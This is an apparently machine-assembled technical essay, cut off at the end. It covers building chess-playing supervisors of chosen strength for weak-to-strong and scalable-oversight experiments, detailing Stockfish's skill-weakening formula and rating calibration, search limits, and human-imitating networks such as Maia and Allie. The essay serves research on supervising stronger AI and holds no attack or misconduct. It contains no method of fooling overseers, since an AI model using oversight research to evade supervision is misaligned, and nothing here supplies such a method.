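# Building Weak Supervisors of Graded Strength from Chess Engines, Human-Imitating Models and Search-Free Networks

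## Game players as supervisors of known strength

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than they are. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines its aim as finding protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Chess programs are convenient for this research because one of club strength can stand in for the human overseer and a stronger one for the advanced AI. An engine (a chess-playing program) far better than either can then be used to check which was right.

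### The missing answer key

Developers steer today's language models largely through training that reinforces the outputs people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reader could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

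The first problem leads to a second, which is the one that matters for experiments. If nobody can check the system's answers, nobody can check whether a method of overseeing it has worked. An experimenter could try a promising method on a superhuman system, get confident and plausible answers, and still not know whether they were right.

The way around this is to stage the situation at a lower level, where somebody does hold the answers. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, laid out the steps:

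1. Build a weak supervisor and have it label a set of problems, mistakes included.
2. Train a stronger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Score supervisor and student against the correct answers, the gold labels, which the student never saw in training.
4. Train another copy of the strong model on gold labels, to find out what it can do when its teacher is right. Its score is the strong ceiling.

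The supervisor stands in for humanity, the student for the superhuman system, and the gold labels, or correct answers, for a judge that humanity will not have. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they used gold labels for evaluation even though the real problem will have none. They tested the design on language tasks, on predicting human preferences between chatbot replies, and on chess puzzles. They reported performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the ceiling that the student closed.

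An older proposal, "sandwiching", does something similar with people, placing a model between humans who know less than it does and humans who know more. But people work slowly, and experts are expensive to hire. Burns and colleagues say an advantage of their design is that it needs no human participants, so it gives results quickly.

The language-model version lacks a good measure of how weak the weak supervisor is, because model size and training compute are only rough proxies for skill at a particular task. In chess, Elo ratings measure players' skill.

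### Measuring strength

That number is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player stands D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players have D = 0 and expect half a point each. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. For 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and E = 1/1.1, about 0.91. The ratio E/(1 − E) equals 10^(D/400), which means that each further 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

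An expected score does not determine the mix of wins, draws and losses. Seventy-six points from a hundred games could be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The formula can also be inverted to convert a match result into a rating gap: D = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)). The documentation of Stockfish, a free engine that has led the field for years, gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner took 19 of the 21 decisive games but scored 58.5 per cent overall, which corresponds to a rating gap of only about 60 points.

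Available players range from a program that picks legal moves at random to engines far stronger than any human. The best human, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Stockfish's developers say the gap between humans and engines can hardly be measured, because a human would first have to take a handful of draws and wins off an engine. That could take many games, since under the formula a player rated 1,000 points below the opponent expects about 0.3 points from a hundred games, or one draw in roughly 160.

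(Subtracting Carlsen's rating from an engine's does not give the distance either, because a rating holds only within the pool of players that produced it. In September 2026 Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, listed the same Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one engine list and at 3829 on another.)

An experimenter can choose a supervisor 200 or 1,000 rating points below the student and play a match between them to check the gap. Economists used a similar arrangement before the weak-to-strong experiments. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) used engines restricted to roughly human strengths alongside a full-strength "super engine", which was the benchmark for judging human decisions.

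### Three ways of choosing a move, on one position

How a player chooses its moves matters as much as its rating, and an old opening trap shows the differences. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nd4, White has a knight on f3 and a bishop on c4. Black has just moved a knight from c6 to d4, which leaves the black pawn on e5 undefended. White has about thirty legal moves, and one of them takes that pawn.

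**Search** means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. The basic procedure, minimax, tries each move, each reply, each reply to that, and so on, then scores the final positions. It works backwards from those scores, assuming that both sides always choose their best move. Engines count depth in half-moves, each a single move by one side. At depth 1, taking the pawn wins a pawn. At depth 2, the search finds Black's reply, queen to g5, which attacks both the white knight and the pawn on g2. White then has a tempting capture on f7 that attacks Black's queen and rook at once, but this line ends in checkmate by Black on the eighth half-move. White's best alternative gives up a piece for two pawns. A deep enough search therefore avoids taking the pawn and chooses a move such as exchanging knights on d4.

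No engine can search every possible line of play, even at millions of positions per second. Stockfish's documentation estimates that a complete minimax search can reach a depth of perhaps 8 to 10. Stockfish searches much deeper by pruning branches that look poor. At high depths, version 15.1 followed an average of about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the twenty to forty available. This pruning makes it overlook some short checkmates that a complete search would have found sooner.

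A **policy network** is a neural network that takes in the position and outputs a probability for each legal move in a single pass, without doing any of this. The probabilities depend on whose moves it learned from. A network trained on beginners' games might put most of its probability on taking the e5 pawn, because beginners take free pawns. One trained on a strong engine's choices would probably favour the exchange on d4, without having worked out the checkmate.

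A **value network** estimates the chance of winning, either from a position or after a given move. To choose a move, one scores all thirty or so legal moves and takes the highest. A good value network gives the capture on e5 a low score because similar positions tended to go badly in its training data. Engines often print such estimates in pawns. On Stockfish's current scale, an advantage of 1.0 corresponds to a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equal opponent, and most of the other games are draws.

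Strong engines combine these parts. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero, uses its network's move probabilities to choose which continuations to search and its value estimates to score the positions where the search stops. Stockfish pairs a small, very fast evaluation network with a much larger search. The search can also be removed, which is useful for making supervisors. Among engines that keep it, the amount of search still matters, and its effects can be less obvious than in the trap. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) gives a position where a strong engine improves on a weak engine's move because its search shows that Black will double rooks on the a-file.

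### Engine verdicts as near-truth

Chess has something like 10^43 legal positions, and the result of perfect play is unknown for nearly all of them. Tablebases, which store precomputed perfect play, cover only endgames with up to seven pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts them with engines, which find strong moves in any position but mostly without guarantees.

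A gold label from an engine is therefore an estimate, though a very good one. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) treats the engine's move as better on average than anything a human could find, but not necessarily as the best move. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, likewise call the engine a "sufficiently high-resolution ruler" for the errors they want to measure, without claiming that it gives the truth.

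The engine's gold labels are usually accurate enough for oversight experiments. If they name the wrong move in a share ε of positions, a player's measured accuracy can differ from its true accuracy by at most ε, and the measured difference between two players can be off by at most 2ε. For example, if the engine errs in 1% of positions and the student's measured accuracy is 20 percentage points above the supervisor's, the true lead is at least 18 points.

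A more practical problem is that many positions have several good moves. Pleiss and colleagues discuss a position from a standard opening, the Ruy López, with Black to move. Stockfish moved a knight to f6. Leela pushed the a-pawn, a reply masters have played for generations. A program choosing legal moves at random happened to pick the same move as Stockfish. Scoring by exact match with Stockfish would therefore mark the random program right and Leela wrong.

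The remedy is to measure how much a move lowers the engine's evaluation. This drop, in hundredths of a pawn, is called centipawn loss. Leela's pawn push had a loss of 13. As a rough guide, Pleiss and colleagues treat a loss below 10 as about as good as the engine's own choice, 50 to 100 as a noticeable mistake, and anything far above 100 as a blunder. They took their evaluations from Stockfish 17.1 at depth 30.

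An engine's verdict deserves less trust in two situations. The first is when the student is nearly as strong as the judge, because the judge may well be wrong in the positions where they disagree. Tablebases help here, but only in endgames. The second is when the student and the judge are related through their training. The Stockfish (2026) release notes for version 19 state that a strong Leela network rescored all the positions used to train Stockfish's own network. If a Leela network is the student and Stockfish the judge, some of their agreement may come from that rescoring. Neither problem matters much for a supervisor of club strength.

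### Making the weaker player

Researchers have three main ways to get a supervisor of chosen strength.

The quickest way to get a supervisor of known strength is to weaken a full-strength engine. Stockfish has a setting that limits it to a requested Elo rating. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) used this setting to generate games at requested ratings such as 2000 and 2500, with the engine choosing its moves partly at random.

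Another way is to imitate people by training a policy network on the games of players in a given rating band to predict the move such a player would make. The network should make the same blunders as people, to the extent that it imitates them accurately.

One can also remove the search from a strong network, so that it plays the move its policy network ranks highest without looking ahead. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela with and without search on three- and four-piece endgames, where they could use tablebases to count every error.

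Three players built in these ways could share a rating and still fail in different positions. An imitator of beginners would probably take the pawn on e5 every time, whereas a weakened engine might avoid the trap and then give up a rook for no reason a human would recognise. This affects how far the results apply to people. One weakness that Burns and colleagues list in their own set-up is that the errors of today's weak models may not resemble those of humans supervising a superhuman system.

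### What a supervisor can hand over

Once built, the supervisor can pass on its judgement in several forms. In the trap position they would look like this:

- **A best move.** The supervisor names one move, say the exchange on d4, and the student trains on it as the right answer.
- **A value.** The supervisor estimates White's winning chances, in the position as it stands or after each possible move.
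- **A preference.** Shown the capture on e5 and the exchange on d4, the supervisor picks the better one. Human raters do the same when they compare two chatbot replies. It is a thin signal, one bit at most, where naming one move out of thirty can carry nearly five.
- **A choice between advisors.** Two stronger players recommend different moves, perhaps with reasons, and the supervisor decides whom to follow.

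A player's Elo rating measures how well it chooses moves, and its skill at the other tasks may differ. Many club players would never find the queen move to g5 on their own, but most of them would see at once that the pawn is poisoned if an advisor showed them the line.

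## Weakening a strong chess engine to a chosen rating

To weaken Stockfish, an experimenter turns on the UCI_LimitStrength option and sets UCI_Elo to the chosen rating. (UCI is the text protocol that other programs use to send commands to a chess engine.) Stockfish converts the rating into a Skill Level from 0 to 20, where 20 is full strength. The experimenter can also set the Skill Level directly, but UCI_Elo takes precedence if both are set, according to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

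### How Stockfish picks a worse move

Below level 20, Stockfish searches as usual but keeps scores for at least four candidate moves. It chooses among them when the search reaches a depth of 1 plus the level, rounded down, so it uses the depth-1 scores at level 0 and the depth-11 scores at level 10. The search may continue after that, but the move doesn't change. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) says the levels don't limit depth, so even level 0 can still look far ahead. This applies only to the search, since level 0 picks its move from the depth-1 scores.

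The rule for choosing is short. In the source code of Stockfish, each candidate with score s gets an adjusted score:

adjusted score = s + [w × (s_best − s) + δ × r] / 128

Here s_best is the score of the best candidate and w, the weakness, is 120 − 2 × level. The gap δ is the difference between the scores of the best and worst candidates, capped at the value of one pawn. The term r is a random whole number from 0 to just below w, drawn separately for each candidate. Stockfish plays the move with the highest adjusted score.

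The first term in the brackets is deterministic and removes most of each inferior move's score deficit relative to the best move. At level 0 only 8/128, or one sixteenth, of the deficit remains; at level 15 about 30 per cent remains. The δ × r term is random, and its range also grows as the level falls.

Suppose White's bishop is under attack and three of the four candidate moves save it. The scores below are invented and are in hundredths of a pawn. The level is 4, so w is 112, and δ is at its cap of 100.

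| Candidate | Score | After the fixed term | Random draw r | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, saves the bishop | 50 | 50.0 | 20 | 65.6 |
| B, saves the bishop | 20 | 46.3 | 65 | 97.0 |
| C, saves the bishop | −10 | 42.5 | 40 | 73.8 |
| D, loses the bishop | −250 | 12.5 | 90 | 82.8 |

Stockfish plays B. If D had drawn 110, its total would have been 98.4 and the bishop would have gone. Over many draws, with the same four scores, the moves come up about this often:

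| Level | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 30% | 27% | 11% |
| 4 | 38% | 32% | 26% | 4% |
| 15 | 51% | 31% | 17% | 0% |

D never appears at level 15 because the formula limits the size of deliberate mistakes. A candidate can overtake the best move only if its deficit is at most about δ × (w − 1)/(128 − w). When δ is one pawn, this limit is 14.9 pawns at level 0, 3.5 at level 10 and 1.8 at level 19. Any larger error must come from the search stopping too early to detect the problem.

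Limiting the choice to four candidates also affects where the engine errs. In a quiet position with ten reasonable moves, all four candidates are reasonable, so the engine can hardly go wrong by its own scores. It errs where good moves are scarce, such as when it is in check, when it must recapture, or when a piece is hanging. In the opening trap described earlier, the poisoned pawn capture drops out of the top four once the search is deep enough to refute it, so the engine can no longer choose it.

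Stockfish seeds its random generator from the clock and has no option to set the seed. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* reports almost as many different move sequences as games across 100,000 games at reduced strength. Experimenters who want repeatable labels should generate them once and store them.

### From a requested rating to a level

The 2026 source code of Stockfish converts a requested rating R in two steps:

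e = (R − 1320) / 1870

level = 37.2473e³ − 40.8525e² + 22.2943e − 0.3114

It then clips the result to between 0 and 19. A requested rating of 2000 gives e = 0.364 and level 4.18, so Stockfish chooses its move at depth 5 with w at about 111.6. A requested rating of 2500 gives level 6.85, and 3000 gives 13.75.

Stockfish introduced those fractional levels in July 2019. Until then the levels were whole numbers, and the steps between them were large. The Stockfish developer Joost VandeVondele (2019) reported in *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207* that level 11 was about 144 rating points stronger than level 10. With the change, Stockfish rounded a fractional level up or down at random, so that 10.25 meant level 10 three times out of four and level 11 otherwise. Over 10,000 games each, levels 10.25, 10.5 and 10.75 were 24, 68 and 99 points stronger than level 10, with a margin of error of about six points.

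The rating option followed two weeks later. VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, calibrated it with a tournament among seventeen settings and two other engines, goldfish and sungorus. Each side had 60 seconds for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move. VandeVondele anchored the ratings by setting goldfish 1.13 at 2000, roughly its rating on a list kept by CCRL, a group that rates engines by playing them against one another.

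| Requested | Measured | Error (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1375 | 1407 | 52 |
| 1467 | 1471 | 51 |
| 1558 | 1522 | 50 |
| 1649 | 1625 | 42 |
| 1740 | 1738 | 43 |
| 1831 | 1829 | 42 |
| 1923 | 1929 | 31 |
| 2014 | 2031 | 30 |
| 2106 | 2104 | 25 |
| 2197 | 2201 | 30 |
| 2289 | 2290 | 28 |
| 2380 | 2366 | 35 |
| 2471 | 2515 | 38 |
| 2562 | 2605 | 39 |
| 2654 | 2666 | 49 |
| 2745 | 2739 | 49 |
| 2837 | 2792 | 51 |

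VandeVondele wrote that every setting agreed with its measured rating within the error bars. Two of the seventeen, 2471 and 2562, miss by a few points, which is not alarming. The anchor is a more serious problem, as VandeVondele pointed out. Goldfish and sungorus were 200 points apart in this tournament but 300 apart on the CCRL list. The calibration was "mostly about internal consistency". The order of the settings is therefore reliable and the gaps hold within that tournament, but a 200-point gap there might be 300 points elsewhere.

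The option has changed twice since. *Dev Builds » 20211031-2143* (xefoci7612, 2021) removed the random rounding, so the weakness w now varies smoothly with the level while the depth jumps at each whole number. Requested ratings of 1950 and 1960 fall on either side of level 4, so the engine chooses its move at depth 4 for the first and depth 5 for the second. Two supervisors with requested ratings this close may therefore differ more in playing strength than the ratings suggest.

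The other change was a new calibration, announced with Stockfish 16. Its developers fitted the curve to games against several versions of another engine, Stash, and the range now runs from 1320 to 3190, on approximately the scale of CCRL's blitz list. A requested rating of 2500 now corresponds to level 6.85, down from about 13.3 under the old calibration. The level probably fell because Stockfish had meanwhile replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network, which would make every level stronger. Because the conversion depends on the version, "Stockfish at 2500" identifies a player only if the version is also given.

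*Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* used version 15.1, which predates the new calibration. The lowest rating it requested was 1320, but the minimum in that version was 1350, so the weakest player ran at 1350. Each move got 10 milliseconds on a shared processor, whereas the calibration games allowed over half a second. The study sensibly treats the requested numbers as labels for settings rather than as ratings.

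Even a perfectly calibrated engine rating would be on a different scale from human ratings. In *UCI_Elo*, a thread on the TalkChess forum for engine developers, one participant used a rule of thumb that puts a human rating of 2000 at about 1657 on a CCRL list. If that is roughly right, a supervisor meant to match a 2000-rated person needs a requested rating well below 2000.

Another limit is how weak the engine can be set. Costalba (2015), in *Dev Builds » 20150129-2135*, noted that even level 0 was too strong for many beginners, and changed the formula to make it about 170 points weaker. The lowest setting today is still nominally 1320, which is above beginner level.

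### Lichess's eight levels

The chess site Lichess goes lower by using Fairy-Stockfish, an offshoot of Stockfish whose skill scale extends down to −20, and combining the skill setting with limits on search depth and time. The settings are public in the code of fishnet, the program that computes the engine's moves for the site.

Their ratings are much less certain. A list in the forum thread *How strong are the stockfish levels?* tries to give over-the-board human ratings, but its poster admitted to more or less making up the lowest three. *Effectively estimating Stockfish Levels' ratings*, a 2023 blog post, uses a total of 75 games between the levels and rated bots on Chess.com. *Stockfish level and its rating* gives Lichess's own nominal figures.

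| Level | Skill | Depth limit | Time (ms) | Forum estimate | 75-game test, Chess.com scale | Lichess's nominal rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 5 | 50 | under 400 | 250 | 800 |
| 2 | −5 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 400 | 1100 |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | 150 | 800 | 1100 | 1400 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 200 | 1100 | 1500 | 1700 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 300 | 1500 | 1700 | 2000 |
| 6 | 11 | 8 | 400 | 1900 | 2100 | 2300 |
| 7 | 16 | 13 | 500 | 2300 | 2900 | 2700 |
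| 8 | 20 | 22 | 1000 | 2800+ | 3200+ | 3000 |

The three columns use different scales, so some disagreement is expected, but a 600-point spread at level 4 is too wide for choosing a supervisor. Trusting the site's own figures does not help either. In *The 'play against computer' levels don't have floating rating anymore*, users traced them to a programmer's commit labelled as an update of estimates, and nobody could establish which rating pool they referred to.

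The lowest levels also behave strangely. In *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, Blass describes a game in which level 2 could have checkmated in one move with a rook, but moved the rook elsewhere and later lost to a beginner. Blass thinks the move was random and points out that limits on depth or time could not explain it.

If Fairy-Stockfish applies the formula unchanged to negative levels, the weakness w is 130 at skill −5. Because this exceeds 128, the fixed term would add more to an inferior move's score than the move's whole deficit, putting worse candidates ahead of better ones. Engines score checkmate far above any amount of material, so the bonus for not giving mate would be much larger than the random term. In the 2023 test, level 1 showed a weakness unlike any human beginner's when it failed for several moves to mate a bare king with a queen and rook, then resigned.

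### Cutting the search short instead

An experimenter can weaken an engine by restricting its search. The engine still plays the move it ranks first, but it ranks the moves after searching less.

A **depth limit** stops the search after a set number of half-moves. With one processor thread, the same engine version and its memory cleared between positions, the engine should give the same move every time on any machine. However, a depth limit adjusts strength only in coarse steps, and the nominal depth only loosely describes how far the engine searches. According to Stockfish's documentation, the engine prunes some lines and follows important ones, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. Depth 5 therefore produces different play in versions that prune differently.

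A **node limit** caps the number of positions the engine examines. It is as repeatable as a depth limit under the same precautions, and it allows much finer adjustment, since the experimenter can choose 1,000 nodes or 1,100. Stockfish can exceed very small limits because it completes depth 1 before obeying them. A developer in *UCI_Elo* objects that a node limit calibrates an engine for only one time control, because its opponents get stronger with more time and it does not. This is a real problem for a sparring partner, but it hardly matters for a supervisor that labels positions without a clock. For that use, a node limit is probably the best of the three.

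A **time limit** is the easiest limit to set but the hardest to reproduce, because a faster chip examines more positions in the same time. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) had this problem with an existing set of labels that Stockfish had produced at 0.05 seconds per move. The study could not recreate the engine that made the labels, so it had to test Stockfish under various other limits to see how closely each agreed with them.

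The time limit can also affect how strongly Stockfish plays at a given skill setting. Stockfish should choose its move when the search reaches a set depth, which is 14 for a requested rating of 3000. If time runs out first, it chooses from the scores it has so far. On a slow machine with a few milliseconds per move, it may therefore play worse than it would elsewhere at the same setting, and the output includes no warning.

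### Faults that spoil a supervisor

Some set-up mistakes produce a supervisor that is far too strong. If UCI_LimitStrength is off, Stockfish ignores UCI_Elo and plays at full strength unless someone has lowered the Skill Level. A subtler mistake is to take the first move of the best line that Stockfish prints while it searches. Stockfish swaps in the weaker move only at the end, so the printed line still starts with the unweakened choice.

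Skill Level does not weaken the printed evaluations, for the same reason. It therefore suits a supervisor that outputs a best move, but it does not weaken one that outputs values or compares two moves by their scores. To weaken those supervisors, the experimenter has to restrict the search or add noise.

Stockfish's MultiPV option sets how many lines the engine reports, but raising it also changes how a weakened engine plays at the same requested rating. If someone raises it to ten to log more evaluations, the engine chooses from ten candidate moves instead of four. The worst of the ten will usually be worse than the fourth, which widens δ, up to its cap.

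Until July 2026, a bug also affected Stockfish at any reduced strength when it had access to endgame tablebases. Macůrek (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817*, traced the cause. The formula assumed that the first move on the list had the highest score, but with tablebases Stockfish orders the list by tablebase rank, so the gap δ could be negative. A negative value wrapped round to a very large number and overflowed, no candidate passed the test, and the engine had no move to play. It then crashed, returned no move, or returned an illegal one. Macůrek reproduced the fault at a requested rating of 2900 with a bare black king on e5 against a king, bishop and knight. After a few attempts, Stockfish returned a move from a1, an empty square, to e5. The corrected code calculates the range of scores directly from the candidates.

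In a labelling run, this bug would affect only endgames. A pipeline that silently drops failed positions would therefore lose only endgame labels, and the supervisor's accuracy would be measured on a different mix of positions from the one intended. For older versions, the simple fix is to turn tablebases off for the supervisor and leave them on for the judge. A supervisor meant to represent a club player should not play endgames perfectly anyway.

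### Whether the mistakes resemble people's

These methods produce a player of roughly the right strength. The best evidence on whether that player makes mistakes in the same positions as people do comes from the researchers who built Maia, a family of networks trained on human games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) uses the term "attenuation problem" for the general question of whether weakening a strong system by some simple means brings it closer to human behaviour or takes it further away.

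They tested fifteen versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth, on games from Lichess. They used nine test sets, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, with about half a million positions in each. They left out moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock and the first ten half-moves of every game, which people play from memory. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the engine chose the move the human had played.

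According to CSSLab, the Toronto group behind the project, the depth-limited engines matched 35 to 40 per cent of human moves. Every version predicted the moves of stronger players better than those of weaker ones. Even at depth 1, Stockfish predicted 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones, so limiting its depth did not make it a model of a weak player.

Accuracy also changed unevenly with depth, falling as the limit dropped from 15 to 7 and rising again as it dropped from 7 to 1. The strongest version was the best predictor for players of almost every rating. On this evidence, the best Stockfish for predicting an 1100-rated player is one that plays far better than that player.

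The experiment tested depth limits, not Skill Level. Skill Level's random choice among candidate moves probably wouldn't do much better, since it doesn't depend on which moves a person would find tempting, but this is an inference.

*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) compared games played by Stockfish at depths 1 to 5 with games played by people of the same estimated rating. Using a measure of tension based on how the pieces on the board interact, it found more tension in the engine's games, whereas people tended to simplify. The ratings match only loosely, because converting such shallow depths to human ratings involves large errors. Still, a supervisor made by limiting Stockfish's depth may play in sharper positions than a person would, and the positions it labels will be sharper too if they come from those games.

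A weakened engine is a good supervisor for testing whether a training pipeline works at all, or for measuring how a student's performance changes with the size of the gap, for example when its teacher is 200 or 800 points weaker. It is a poor supervisor for predicting what happens when the teacher is a person. Human players of similar strength tend to make the same mistakes, and a student can learn a shared mistake as though it were a rule, whereas random errors partly cancel out over many labels. A student that does well under a randomly weakened Stockfish may therefore have had an easier task than one that learns from people.

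## Models that imitate human players at a chosen rating

A supervisor can learn human mistakes from human games. Lichess publishes its games with the players' ratings, every move and the time left on the clock. Each move is a training example of what a player of a given rating did in a given position.

### Learning the move people played

The learner is a policy network trained to predict the move the person played, even if that move lost the queen. The usual loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move played. Suppose a player falls for the opening trap described earlier and takes the pawn on e5. If the network gave that capture a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. If it gave 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over millions of positions.

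This loss is lowest on average when the network gives each move a probability equal to the share of players who choose it. If 40 per cent of players at some level take a pawn in a given position, the best probability for that capture is 0.4. An ideal imitator would therefore blunder as often as people do, and in the same positions.

To imitate players at a chosen rating, researchers can train a separate network on the games of each rating band. They can also train one network on games from players of all ratings and give it the players' ratings as an extra input, which is called skill conditioning.

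### From nine networks to one

Maia, from 2020, uses a separate network for each rating band. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted Lichess games into nine bands of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900, keeping only games in which both players fell in the same band. They trained each network on 12 million games, using the network design of Leela Chess Zero. The input was the position plus the previous twelve half-moves, and including those half-moves raised move-matching accuracy by about three percentage points. Adding even a little search lowered accuracy by five to ten points, so Maia plays without it.

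Each network predicted players near its own band best, usually those one band higher. Maia-1100 did best on players rated in the 1200s (50.8 per cent) and Maia-1900 on those in the 1900s (52.9 per cent). Weakened engines show no such pattern. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested versions of Leela saved before its training had finished, and one of them matched 40 per cent of human moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. So neither stopping an engine's training early nor limiting Stockfish's depth produces a model of a weak human.

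The nine networks play more alike than one would expect from their labels. Maia-1100 and Maia-1900 chose the same move in 65 per cent of the test positions, and neighbouring networks agreed in nearly 80 per cent. If an experimenter used Maia-1100 to supervise Maia-1900, the two would disagree in only about a third of positions.

Separate training also makes the networks inconsistent with one another. Maia-1300 and Maia-1500 might both solve a position that Maia-1400 gets wrong. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) counted the positions in which the probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating. This happened in about 1 per cent of positions with the original Maia and 27 per cent with their new model, Maia-2.

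Maia-2 is a single network with eleven rating bands, which *Playing Dumb* (2026) lists as running from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The band affects the network's attention, the operation that decides how much each feature of the position influences the others. For each feature the network computes a query vector and a key vector. The better a query matches a key, the more weight the network gives to the feature with that key. Maia-2 adds a term for the ratings to every query:

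Q* = Q + [e_a, e_o] W

Here e_a and e_o are learned vectors for the rating bands of the player to move and the opponent, joined end to end, and W is a learned matrix. The attention weights are softmax(Q*Kᵀ/√d), where K holds the keys, d is their length and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. Changing the band changes the queries, so the same position leads to different weights and possibly a different move. The network extracts board features before it receives the rating, so a low setting doesn't necessarily erase them.

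Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million Rapid games, in which each player has roughly 8 to 15 minutes. They included games between players of unequal rating, which the original Maia had left out. Changing the mover's rating band altered the chosen move in up to 22 per cent of positions, while changing the opponent's band altered it in at most 6 per cent. Maia-1100 and Maia-1900 disagreed much more often, in 35 per cent of positions, though the positions tested were different. Some of their disagreement probably came from training the two networks separately.

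### Ratings on a continuous scale

A model with eleven rating bands still treats players rated 1501 and 1599 as identical. Allie, the model in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025), instead learns one vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and represents any rating in between as a mixture of the two.

Allie predicts the next move in a game from the two players' ratings, the time control and the moves so far, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. It also predicts how long a person would think and who will win. Zhang and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on 91 million blitz games, which give each player a few minutes.

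Allie can also search by simulating possible continuations. It uses its predicted moves to decide which lines to follow and its predicted results to score them. The number of simulations is the predicted thinking time multiplied by a constant, set so that the average is 50 per move. A difficult decision therefore gets more simulations than an obvious recapture. The search also penalizes moves that people would be unlikely to play.

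Maia-3, released in May 2026, also mixes two learned vectors. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, place the weak endpoint at 0 and the strong one at 5000. The vector for a rating k is

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000

For a rating of 1500, γ is 3500/5000, or 0.7, so the network receives 0.7 times the weak vector plus 0.3 times the strong one. For 1600, the weights are 0.68 and 0.32. Each extra 100 points changes the input by the same small amount, although the later layers can turn these equal steps into unequal changes in play. The weak and strong vectors correspond to ratings of 0 and 5000, which nobody in the data has, and serve only to define the line on which real ratings lie.

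Maia-3 receives one such vector for each player, along with the current position and the seven before it. It treats the 64 squares as separate inputs and learns which squares are relevant to one another in a given position, such as those a rook's move apart. Monroe and colleagues used the same architecture to train a much stronger network for Leela. The training games are Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that 22 rating bins contribute equally, because players of middling strength would otherwise have dominated.

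*Otter* (2026) adds the remaining clock time and the last 20 moves as inputs, and reports state-of-the-art accuracy with only 15.3 million parameters.

### How often the predictions are right

Zhang and colleagues built a test set that later work has reused. It has 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, without the first five moves of each game or any moves made with under 30 seconds left. Monroe and colleagues report these accuracies on it, each with a margin of error of 0.1 points:

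| Model | Parameters | Search | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | no | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium version | 23 million | no | 56.6% |
| Allie | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Allie | 355 million | no | 55.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 92 million in all | no | 51.6% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model that nobody built for chess, scored 53.7 per cent, ahead of both older Maias.

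The comparison is somewhat unfair to Maia-2 and the original Maia. Maia-2 was trained on Rapid games, but the test uses blitz games. The comparison lists the original Maia as a model without move history, although its developers gave it twelve half-moves of history. If the test left those out, its score of 51.6 per cent may be a couple of percentage points too low.

An independent check points the same way, though. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, compared the models on Rapid games, which suit Maia-2 and are unfamiliar to Maia-3:

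| Players' rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3 (79 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| 2800+ | 48.5% | 58.0% |

No model can predict close to 100 per cent of human moves, because people of the same rating play different moves in the same position. Suppose half of them choose one move, 30 per cent a second and 20 per cent a third. Even a model that estimates these proportions exactly can predict only one move, so it will be right at most half the time. Tang and colleagues point out that even the same player won't always repeat a choice.

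The ceiling on prediction accuracy seems to be lowest for weak players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy levels off at around 50 per cent at low and intermediate ratings, where play is simple but inconsistent. Larger models predict these players' moves only slightly better, but they improve much more on strong players, whose moves are consistent but take more skill to predict. An accuracy of 52 per cent on 1100-rated players may therefore be close to the best possible.

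Accuracy also depends only on the model's top move. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, depends on the probability the model gave to the move actually played. A perplexity of 4 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves. Maia-2 has a perplexity of 4.07, down from 4.67, the best figure for the original Maia. Perplexity is the more relevant measure for an experimenter who wants a supervisor with realistic error rates.

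### The rating imitated is not the rating achieved

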